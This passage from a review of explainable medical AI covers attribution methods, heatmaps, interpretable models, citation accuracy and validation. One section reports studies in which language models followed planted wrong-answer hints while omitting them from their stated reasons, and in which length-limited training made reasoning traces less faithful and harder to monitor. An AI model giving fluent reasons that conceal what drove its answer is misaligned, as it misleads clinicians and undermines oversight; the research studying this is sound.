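The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the reference group:

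sum of contributions = prediction for this patient − average prediction for the reference group

Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's contribution is the same as when that input is considered alone.

Completeness alone means that an input's contribution may not show how the risk changes near the patient's own value. Suppose a model with a single input, lactate, gives a patient a 20% risk, and the average risk in the reference group is also 20%. Lactate's contribution must equal the difference between the two, which is zero. It would be zero whether the risk was rising steeply, falling or flat around the patient's lactate level, because it depends on the model's predictions for other patients, whose lactate may be very different from this patient's.

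Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For a sufficiently flexible kind of model, they show that one can always construct two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but give the input the same contribution. So for any rule that infers "rising" or "falling" from the contribution:

guaranteed sensitivity + guaranteed specificity ≤ 1

If the rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising risk at least 80% of the time, the highest rate that can be guaranteed for recognising a falling risk is 20%. Guessing at random, with an 80% chance of answering "rising", achieves the same rates.

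Two conditions apply. The reference group must include values outside the small range in question, which it almost always does. The type of model must also be flexible enough. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and in linear models the contributions do give the right direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this is only a worst case or also happens in networks trained on real data. On eight standard datasets, they changed inputs directly and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients, were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of an input's effect and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was near chance on images.

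*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. It proposes crediting groups of inputs instead of individual inputs. For the sepsis patient, a grouped explanation could give 30 points to lactate and low blood pressure together, which avoids splitting the points arbitrarily between them.

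Explanation is still possible, and SHAP still correctly divides the difference between a prediction and the average among the inputs. But a doctor looking at "lactate +16" is quite likely to wonder what would happen if the lactate were lower, and she can't learn that from the figure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, a developer could vary the lactate value, keep everything else fixed and plot the predicted risk. That takes more computing than reading off one number, but it seems quite manageable for a model with named inputs. It is less clear which changes to try with images.

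### Can a clinician use the heatmap?

A radiologist would probably expect a heatmap for a collapsed lung to highlight that lung. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how well humans do.

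Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of cases where the map's brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% worse. Small or intricate findings were the hardest, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% worse. On two of the ten findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did.

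These figures measure whether a heatmap points at the disease, which is different from whether it is faithful to the model. A faithful heatmap of the Mount Sinai model, for example, would have highlighted traces of the X-ray machine rather than the disease. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the heatmap method could cause poor localisation.

It is more useful for a clinician to know whether a strange-looking heatmap is a sign that the prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained their two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false. For each flag, the researchers calculated how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the background. They compared this with the network's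 confidence, meaning how far its score lay above the threshold.

Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct flag above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's confidence scored 0.646 and its heatmaps 0.484. In Hanoi the heatmaps reached 0.618, still below confidence at 0.685. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital did not help at any site, and the margins of error rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong flags at the training hospital, but with correct flags in Hanoi.

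The likely reason is that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights the chest whether the prediction is right or wrong. This would happen even with a perfectly faithful map. For this type of convolutional network, the values in the full map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap only shows where the evidence lies, which turned out to be little help in judging whether the evidence was sound.

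The study used only one summary of each map, and no radiologist looked at the maps. A specialist might notice something that the chest measure misses, such as highlighting on a rib where the model reports fluid. Other kinds of explanation may also suit clinicians better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found clearer links to better results for examples and medical concepts than for heatmaps, though it calls the evidence fragile. A vendor can also deliberately design an explanation that looks trustworthy but leaves out part of what drove the prediction.

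### Rudin's case for interpretable models

One way to avoid the many problems with explanations of black boxes is to use models that people can read. Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions, and her case rests on several premises that one can accept or reject separately.

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must predict less accurately. When the data are structured, with meaningful inputs such as age or blood pressure, she finds that complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm could. Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending.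 It draws on more than 130 factors, but three short rules based on age and past crimes predict equally well.

This is good evidence that developers should try a readable model first, though according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most never do. But it doesn't settle which model is better for a particular clinical dataset. If a complex model is right in 85% of cases and a readable one in 84%, the readable one makes ten more errors per 1,000 patients. To make up for this, its readability would have to help doctors correct at least ten errors they would otherwise have missed. Where the two are equally accurate, Rudin's argument is very hard to reject, because the hospital loses no accuracy and no longer has to worry about whether the explanation is faithful.

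Her position is harder to defend for images and speech. She grants that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that developers can build some interpretability into the network without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) attempts this with a transformer whose design shows how much each patch of the image contributes to the prediction. The maps of these contributions changed substantially when the researchers randomised the model's weights, as they should. But knowing which patches counted does not let a doctor follow the calculation the way they can follow a pneumonia score.

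A compromise is to split the task between a network and a readable rule. The network could measure the width of the heart on an X-ray, and the rule could then compare it with the width of the chest. The doctor can check the measurement with a ruler. In Copenhagen, developers could in principle replace the model that classifies the transcript with a short list of weighted phrases, but only a test could show whether the list would find as many cardiac arrests.

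Rudin next argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, she adds, nobody can trust it, because nobody knows which cases those are. Even a surrogate that reproduces every prediction may use different inputs. For example, it might use race to reproduce a reoffending score when the original model used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

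This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against explanations that make a narrower claim. The statement "With normal lactate the model would have given 16%" is accurate even though it doesn't describe the whole model, and anyone with access to the model can verify it by running the model again.

Rudin's next complaint is that explanations are incomplete. She shows two heatmaps from a network that classified a photograph of a husky, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. The complaint seems right about heatmaps, and the error-detection results from Chapagai and colleagues support it. It is weaker against prototypes, which at least show what the model compared the image with.

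She also argues that black boxes are hard to combine with information outside the database. For example, a doctor may know that her patient had a seizure just before the blood test, which can raise lactate without infection. She can leave the lactate points out of a readable score, but with a black box she needs a way to rerun the model without the raised lactate. Subtracting the SHAP contribution would mislead her, as it did with the mixed-up sample. A vendor could solve this by letting users change an input and see the new risk, so the premise holds for many black boxes as vendors sell them, but not for every possible one.

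Finally, Rudin warns that complicated models make human error more likely. If a score requires 130 entries and clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Many hospital systems take their inputs straight from the electronic record, which avoids typing errors but not outdated values or wrong units. Engineers looking for such a fault also have to debug both the model and its explanation.

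### When a simple model stops being readable

Rudin's alternative also has limits. She cites research that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, so no dispatcher could follow a regression with the Swedish dispatch model's 2,367 variables, even though it would be open to inspection. Amann and colleagues question whether inherently transparent models exist at all.

With some models, a doctor can follow the prediction for one patient but cannot understand the model as a whole. For example, a decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endpoints. A doctor can follow the ten answers that led to her patient's result, but she cannot review the whole tree to check whether it treats similar patients consistently.

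Correlated inputs can make even a short model hard to interpret. If a regression includes two measures of kidney function that rise and fall together, it may give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one. A doctor who follows the arithmetic could still easily conclude, wrongly, that poor kidney function on the second measure protects the patient. Some inputs are also hard to interpret on their own, such as a ratio of two logarithms or the output of another model.

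Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on who has to read it. Developers can test this fairly easily by giving the model to a few of the doctors who will use it and asking them to work out a prediction by hand, then to say what would happen if one value changed.

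## Technical feasibility: explanations written by language models

A large language model, which is trained on text to write plausible continuations, can always produce an explanation. A doctor who asks one for a diagnosis can also ask for reasons and get fluent ones within seconds, whether or not they had anything to do with the diagnosis. It remains uncertain whether those reasons are faithful and, if they aren't, whether she can check the diagnosis in some other way.

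### Rationales, reasoning traces and citations

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and raised creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) should take the lower dose of apixaban, a blood thinner. The model's answer is yes, and the screen might show up to three kinds of supporting text.

A rationale is a short justification written with the answer, such as "the patient's age and kidney function increase the risk of bleeding." A reasoning trace is the working text that some models generate before they answer, often at great length. A citation points to an outside source, such as the drug's prescribing information, which recommends half the dose for patients who meet two of three criteria: age 80 or over, low body weight and raised creatinine.

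Readers usually take the rationale and the trace as descriptions of how the model reached its answer. Either can be medically correct and still unfaithful. If the referral letter already listed the lower dose, the model may have copied it and then written the argument about bleeding. That does no harm here, but if the letter had listed the wrong dose, the model might have argued for it just as fluently. A citation concerns the medicine rather than the model, so the doctor can look it up without knowing how the model works.

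### Do the stated reasons include what changed the answer?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue to the question. If the model switches to the answer the cue favours but doesn't mention the cue in its stated reasons, those reasons have omitted something that influenced the output.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

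| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A doctor reading the explanations from two of the models would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint that led to it. The third model acknowledged the hint more often but still followed it. The test is rather artificial, since few patient records contain a line stating the correct answer, and the keyword search for acknowledgements may have missed subtle ones.

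A second test in the same study is harder to interpret. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. But as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, the test cannot distinguish unnecessary steps from redundant ones. If fever and a high white cell count both suggest infection, removing either one may change nothing even though the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made correct ones wrong. However, the models had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and their overall accuracy fell slightly.

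Reasoning traces seem to reveal more. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 150 medical questions with more realistic cues, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues favour a particular (wrong) answer. Another language model checked each trace for signs of the cue's influence. When one of the tested models gave the cued answer, its trace was judged to ignore the cue only 6% of the time.

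This figure rose to 40% after the researchers trained the model to reason within a very small word budget. In one question, a teenager developed muscle rigidity and a fever after surgery, and the cue pointed to the wrong drug. The original model gave the cue as its reason, while the trained version gave clinical reasons for the same wrong drug. Milder shortening usually did little damage, but vendors have an incentive to shorten traces because long ones cost money and take time.

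A doctor may also never read the trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 general and scientific exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, words referring to it appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. Median trace length ranged across models from 827 to 3,818 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 600 to 2,900 words. A trace of 2,900 words would take more than ten minutes to read.

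These percentages depend on the hints used and on how acknowledgement is judged, so they should not be treated as fixed properties of a model. Young cites a 2025 finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, but measured 74.8% with more explicit hints and a different way of judging the traces. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.3% of traces counted as faithful under a method that accepted any mention of the professor, but 53.9% did under a stricter method that required the reasoning to depend on the hint.

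Even when a trace identifies the right factor, it can be a poor guide to what the model will predict for the next patient. One of the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested predicted diabetes almost entirely from blood glucose, and glucose appeared in its traces as the deciding factor. After the model was trained to shorten its reasoning, glucose still appeared as the main risk, but the model now predicted diabetes in about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose.

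An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it mentions a raised creatinine that the doctor overlooked, she can confirm the value in the chart. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 25 physicians thought aloud about sepsis cases, information from AI systems could prompt them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, as well as to accept or reject a recommendation. But a doctor who uses a rationale to check the clinical details learns little about whether to trust the model next time.

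### Do the cited sources support the answer?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Models often fail at the first. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, only 49.34% of citations had fully correct bibliographic details. Some of the errors were typing mistakes, so not all the incorrect citations were invented. But the study did not check whether the correctly cited papers supported the claims, so the share of usable citations could be even lower.

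Retrieval largely solves the problem of invented references. The system searches a library of real documents and passes the most relevant extracts to the model, which bases its answer on them. The extracts may still not prove the answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* classes a source as only partial support if it backs the broader topic but not the cited statement. For the apixaban question, a page on bleeding risk in kidney disease would be partial support because it doesn't settle the dose.

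*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) directly measured whether cited sources supported the answers of CORA, a dermatology assistant. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, and repeats the search if it classifies the evidence as insufficient. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, 60.6% of the individual sources supported CORA's answer, and 80.2% of answers had at least one supporting source. These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because the study included only questions for which CORA had classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

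### How physicians used CORA's citations

In the main part of the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the source names so that physicians would not favor a passage because it came from a famous guideline.

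Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
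|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician | Kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The lower row is alarming because physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to sources that are on topic but don't show that the answer is correct.

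Physicians also rejected correct advice 33 times when no citation looked supportive, more than twice the 15 errors that convincing citations accompanied. In the table, CORA was right in 84% of cases with a citation judged supportive and 67% of cases without one, but physicians reacted as if the difference were much larger. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right about 87.5% of the time, which is better than they did with its help.

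The evidence also never led a physician to the correct answer in the 44 cases where she and CORA had both been wrong. In six other cases, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.

The study does not show that citations caused any of this, because the researchers did not randomise citation support. Physicians rated it after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found the answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. Her rating would then reflect her inclination to switch rather than cause it. No group saw the answers without citations, so the added value of the citations is unknown, and part of the overall gain may come from a second look at the question. The holding rates are also based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that would vary answer correctness and citation quality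 separately.

### Wrong advice with reasons attached

A randomised trial comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

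Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses, from 15 correct out of 20 to 16, so the 7.2 points combine the effect of the reasons with that of slightly better advice. The reasons still showed a benefit after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the difference shrank to about four points and was not significant. They point out that this also removes cases where the help mattered most.

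Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians to spot errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to this if the alternative is a diagnosis without such reasons. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons, and 25.0% or 30.6% of those without, depending on whether the brief text beside the diagnosis was accurate. When they were given a list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. So the reasons look fairly harmless here, and the list may have been what misled radiologists.

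GPT-4 made its own mistakes in this trial, and not always on the same cases in each format. Participants were not randomly assigned to see the same wrong advice with or without reasons. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which flawed language-model advice made physicians less accurate despite their training in AI literacy, but that advice was shown without evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes doctors more likely to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

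### Is there time to check?

The best argument for explanations from language models is that they can include citations. A doctor who reads the three criteria for reducing an apixaban dose can check them against the patient's age, weight and creatinine. She can do this whether the model used the criteria, copied the referral letter or guessed, so the explanation's faithfulness doesn't matter for that decision. A citation can also give her knowledge she lacks, which a heatmap of her patient's X-ray can't.

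The argument only works if the doctor reads the source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, outside medicine, in which people opened at least one cited source only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own fact-checking experiment with 208 lay participants, the evidence was one click away on the same screen. Participants called it the most useful information they had, but used it less when the system also gave a written explanation. If doctors behave similarly, a good rationale beside a citation could reduce the checking that makes the citation valuable.

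The CORA study gives a rough idea of the time involved. It estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or about 75 to 115 seconds each, including the physician's first answer and the rating of passages already on screen with the relevant sentences highlighted. Finding the right paragraph in a long guideline would take longer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without averaged 565, but the difference was not significant. Even if the 46-second saving is real, one careful check could cancel it out.

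A doctor could save time by answering first and checking only when the model disagrees. In the CORA study, this would have meant checking 30% to 36% of the questions. At a minute and a half per check, that averages about half a minute per question. She would miss errors she shares with the model, but reading the sources didn't correct those in the study either. The bigger difficulty is that doctors often consult a model because they have no answer yet.

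More time would not solve the whole problem. The physicians in the CORA study had to rate every source, and most still abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Checking probably works best when a short passage can answer the question, as with a dose, an interaction or a contraindication. For an unexplained rash, a source can describe the suggested disease accurately without showing whether the patient has it.

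## Level of validation: testing the model and testing the explanation

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert with an explanation panel needs to test the risk figure and the panel separately, because the figure describes the patient and the panel describes the model.

### Steps in testing the model

Developers usually test retrospective accuracy first, by running the model on old records kept out of training and counting how often it was right. External testing repeats this with patients from other hospitals or later years, where the equipment, mix of illnesses and staff habits may differ. In a prospective test, the model runs on patients as they arrive. It can run silently at first, with the hospital storing the outputs but not showing them to anyone. This can reveal practical faults, such as blood results that reach the model too late to be useful.

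None of these steps shows whether the alert helps anyone. Researchers can only learn this by assigning the alert at random and comparing outcomes with and without it.

Performance can drop sharply between steps. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of systems that read images in places such as emergency departments, village clinics and mobile screening vans. One study tested breast ultrasound software in Mexico. With standard equipment, the software detected 95% of cancers and correctly cleared 79% of the other cases. When research coordinators with 30 minutes of training took the images on portable devices, it detected 86% of cancers and correctly cleared 33% of the other cases.

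Wadie and colleagues rank studies by what they measure. Technical accuracy is the lowest level, followed by process measures such as time to diagnosis, documented clinical actions, patients' health, and effects on the health system and the population. Of the 20 studies, three measured only accuracy, 13 reached process measures and four reached documented clinical actions. None measured patients' health, although three enrolled more than 5,000 people each.

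### Steps in testing the explanation

| Step | Question | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what caused the output? | The panel names lactate, but the model ignores lactate |
| Stability | Do nearly identical inputs, or two runs on the same input, give similar explanations? | The patient's temperature goes from 38.1 to 38.2 °C, the risk stays at 31%, and the main reason changes from lactate to age |
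| Comprehension | Do the intended users understand it correctly? | Doctors read "lactate +16" as the fall in risk if lactate were normal |
| Effect on decisions | Do users decide better with it than with the output alone? | Doctors follow more of the good advice but also more of the bad |
| Effect on patients | Does anyone's health improve? | Doctors feel surer of their decisions, but patients do no better |

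Stability is the easiest of these to misinterpret. A panel that showed "age, lactate, blood pressure" for every patient would be perfectly stable but give the doctor no useful information. An unstable explanation can also be faithful if the model's calculation changes abruptly, for example at a body temperature of 38.2 °C.

Passing one set of tests is not evidence of passing the other. If a programming error made the panel show the reasons for the previous patient, the alert would still pass every accuracy test, because those tests don't cover the panel. It might even do well in a randomised trial if busy doctors read only the number.

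An explanation can also pass its tests when the model is unsafe to use. Researchers once trained a model on records of pneumonia patients and found that it gave people with asthma a lower risk of dying. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A score that subtracted a point for asthma would be faithful, stable and easy to understand, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would put patients with asthma in danger.

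### The argument that validation is enough

Some writers think that a hospital only needs to test the model. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes their reasoning as a consistency argument, according to which models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters most about a medical tool is how well it works for patients.
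2. Careful testing shows how well it will work for the next patient.
3. Explanations of individual outputs do not reliably show whether those outputs are right.
4. Medicine already uses treatments that work without knowing how they work.
5. So a model that has passed careful testing needs no explanation.

Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, largely accept the first premise for current patients. They think accuracy is usually enough to justify acting today, and that the best reason to look for causal explanations is to improve care for future patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects that doctors also owe their patients reasons, even when the results are reliable. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can confirm the output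 independently, as a writer can check a spellchecker's corrections.

This is partly a disagreement about what good care includes, which no accuracy test can settle. The other premises depend more on facts.

### Does testing cover the next patient?

Suppose the sepsis model is right for 90% of patients in an external test. The doctor on duty then knows that about one output in ten is wrong, but not which one. Defenders of black boxes can reply that the model could also give a certainty score for each output. If it made 100 errors in 1,000 patients, withholding the 200 least certain outputs might avoid 60 of the errors. The doctor would then see 800 outputs, of which 40 (5%) were wrong.

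She still could not pick out those 40. Deep learning systems can be highly confident and wrong, as Amann and colleagues note. But this objection supports explanations only if they would help her find some of the 40. On the chest X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues tested, a network's confidence was a better guide to its errors than its heatmaps were.

Conditions also change after the test. For example, the laboratory might buy a new analyser that reads lactate slightly too high. Staff usually monitor for such changes by comparing the alerts with what later happened to the patients. This works but can be slow. If a service gets five alerts a day and the share of correct ones falls from 20% to 15%, a rough calculation suggests that staff would need about 370 alerts, or two and a half months, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Successful treatment also complicates the count. If an alert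 prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct alert will look false in the records.

An explanation could reveal a fault more quickly. If the panel suddenly gave lactate as the main reason for every patient on the ward, a doctor might phone the laboratory the same day. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that individual users can notice odd reasons and report them, which helps uncover faults that affect many patients. People seem to agree on this use, since even prominent critics of explanations for individual patients accept it. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems.

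A test set can also leave out a group of patients, or include too few of them to show anything. For example, a test set of 2,000 patients might include 100 with sepsis, five of them from a minority group that makes up 5% of the whole set. If the model catches 83 of the 95 septic patients in the majority and two of the five in the minority, its sensitivity is 85% overall but 40% for the minority, and five patients are too few to conclude much about that group.

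To address this, Amann and colleagues propose that the Copenhagen system detect unfamiliar dialects and withhold its prediction. This works when the missing group's data look different, but they may not. Beta-blockers, for instance, slow the heart, so a patient who takes them can have sepsis with a normal pulse. If the model has no access to medication lists, her values fall well within the range of the training data and the detector does not flag them. Even when detection works, the group avoids bad advice only because it gets no advice. Developers would do better to recruit enough of these patients to test the model on them properly.

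A doctor may also rely on good test results for a condition that differs from the one she treats. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury in models that predict it. Most of the models were described as using the same international definition, but many left out urine output, the part of that definition that best predicts how patients will do. Even "weight" could mean measured, estimated or ideal weight. The doctor needs clear documentation of these definitions, which an explanation of a single output would not provide.

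### Can an explanation expose a wrong output?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known defence of the third premise. In Cinà and colleagues' summary, it argues that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not judge its output for one patient. Users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

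Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images, since the inputs in a health record have clear meanings. If the explanation lists body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons for this patient. She may also see that the model gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries her, and decide not to trust the output.

This is a fair correction, but Cinà and colleagues show only that a doctor could check such an explanation. The fourth step in the table tests whether doctors then reject the wrong outputs and keep the right ones, and the result may differ between systems.

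### The comparison with drugs

Pierce and colleagues note that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without understanding its mechanism, and that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked. They also quote the philosopher Alex London, who argues that in medicine the ability to intervene effectively often comes from experience and precedes understanding. Plausible theories can even do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

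Pierce and colleagues repeat two of the objections to comparing algorithms with aspirin. The first is that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Some models do change this way, but a hospital can freeze a model and test each update before using it. The second objection is better. People decide how an algorithm works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature, so developers can at least try to build a more understandable model, as Rudin wants them to.

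Cinà and colleagues instead draw a comparison with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways that the operator needs to control. They add that medicine's willingness to use poorly understood treatments may be a problem to fix rather than a standard to copy.

The history of scurvy supports them to some extent. The Royal Navy later replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on Arctic voyages. Because the navy did not know how lemons prevented scurvy, it could not know that this change mattered. The comparison therefore shows that doctors may reasonably use something they cannot explain, but not that they lose nothing by doing so.

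### The circular problem

Advice also differs from a drug in that it has no effect until somebody follows it, whereas a drug acts on the body once the patient takes it. Amann and colleagues described the resulting circular problem in the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers had to act on alerts before the trial could show that the alerts helped.

Even partial reluctance to follow a model's advice makes its benefit much harder to detect in a trial. Suppose a model would raise the share of correct decisions by five percentage points if users took all of its good advice. If they take only a fifth of it, the gain is one point. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial would need about 25 times as many patients.

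Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, make the related point that a trial without a benefit does not prove the algorithm useless, because the tool may deliver its help in an unhelpful way. They also show why the length of a trial matters. The immediate effect is what happens when a doctor receives the advice for the first time, and the habituation effect is the further change once she is used to it. Together they give the overall effect:

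overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If doctors ignore a sepsis alert at first but learn from experience that it is good, the immediate effect might be zero and the habituation effect four percentage points. A trial that ended after a week would miss the benefit. The opposite could happen with a poor alert, as early enthusiasm gives way to alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour. They recommend giving some users the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping it at different times for the rest.

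A hospital can test a model's accuracy before anyone trusts it, by running it without displaying its alerts and later showing staff what it would have caught in their own patients. The teaching course that Amann and colleagues propose would present this kind of evidence. They want the course ready while the trial is still being planned, so that users can criticise it. Another option is to ask users for an action that takes little effort and doesn't require them to trust the model. For example, a nurse can recheck a patient's temperature and blood pressure after every alert even if she expects most alerts to be false.

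Explanations might also persuade users to act, as Amann and colleagues hope. But the users' confidence then rests on the explanation, and if nobody has tested that either, they are still relying on something unvalidated. The trial might succeed because the reasons helped doctors recognise good advice, or only because the explanation panel made them more compliant.

### How often researchers test explanations

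Researchers seldom get as far as asking. Wadie and colleagues sorted their 20 studies by what each had done about explainability:

| What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Did not mention explainability | 15 |
| Produced explanations but did not report showing them to clinical users | 3 |
| Showed explanations to users | 2 |
| Tested whether users understood them | 0 |
| Tested whether they affected decisions | 0 |

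The two studies that showed users explanations did so in different ways. In one, radiologists reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis in India saw heatmaps. It covered 25,598 people, so the researchers had plenty of cases to compare decisions with and without the heatmaps. In the other, on intestinal worms in Madagascar, local health workers saw boxes around objects in a microscope image, with confidence scores. A box is probably easier to check than a heatmap, because the health worker can look inside it for a worm egg.

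These numbers may not hold for retrospective studies or ordinary radiology departments, which Wadie and colleagues excluded. A commercial product may also have an explanation feature that a study of its accuracy doesn't mention. Wadie and colleagues' scale has no level for faithfulness, so a study could score well with a heatmap that doctors understood and acted on but that had little to do with the model.

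The review also weakens the validated-black-box argument, which depends on the model having passed careful testing, because few of the systems reviewed had. Wadie and colleagues rated 14 of the 20 studies at high or very high risk of bias. The most common problem was that researchers did not give everyone the same definitive test. If only patients with a positive result get that test, the study doesn't count the patients the system missed, and the system's sensitivity looks better than it is.

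### Why neither kind of test can replace the other

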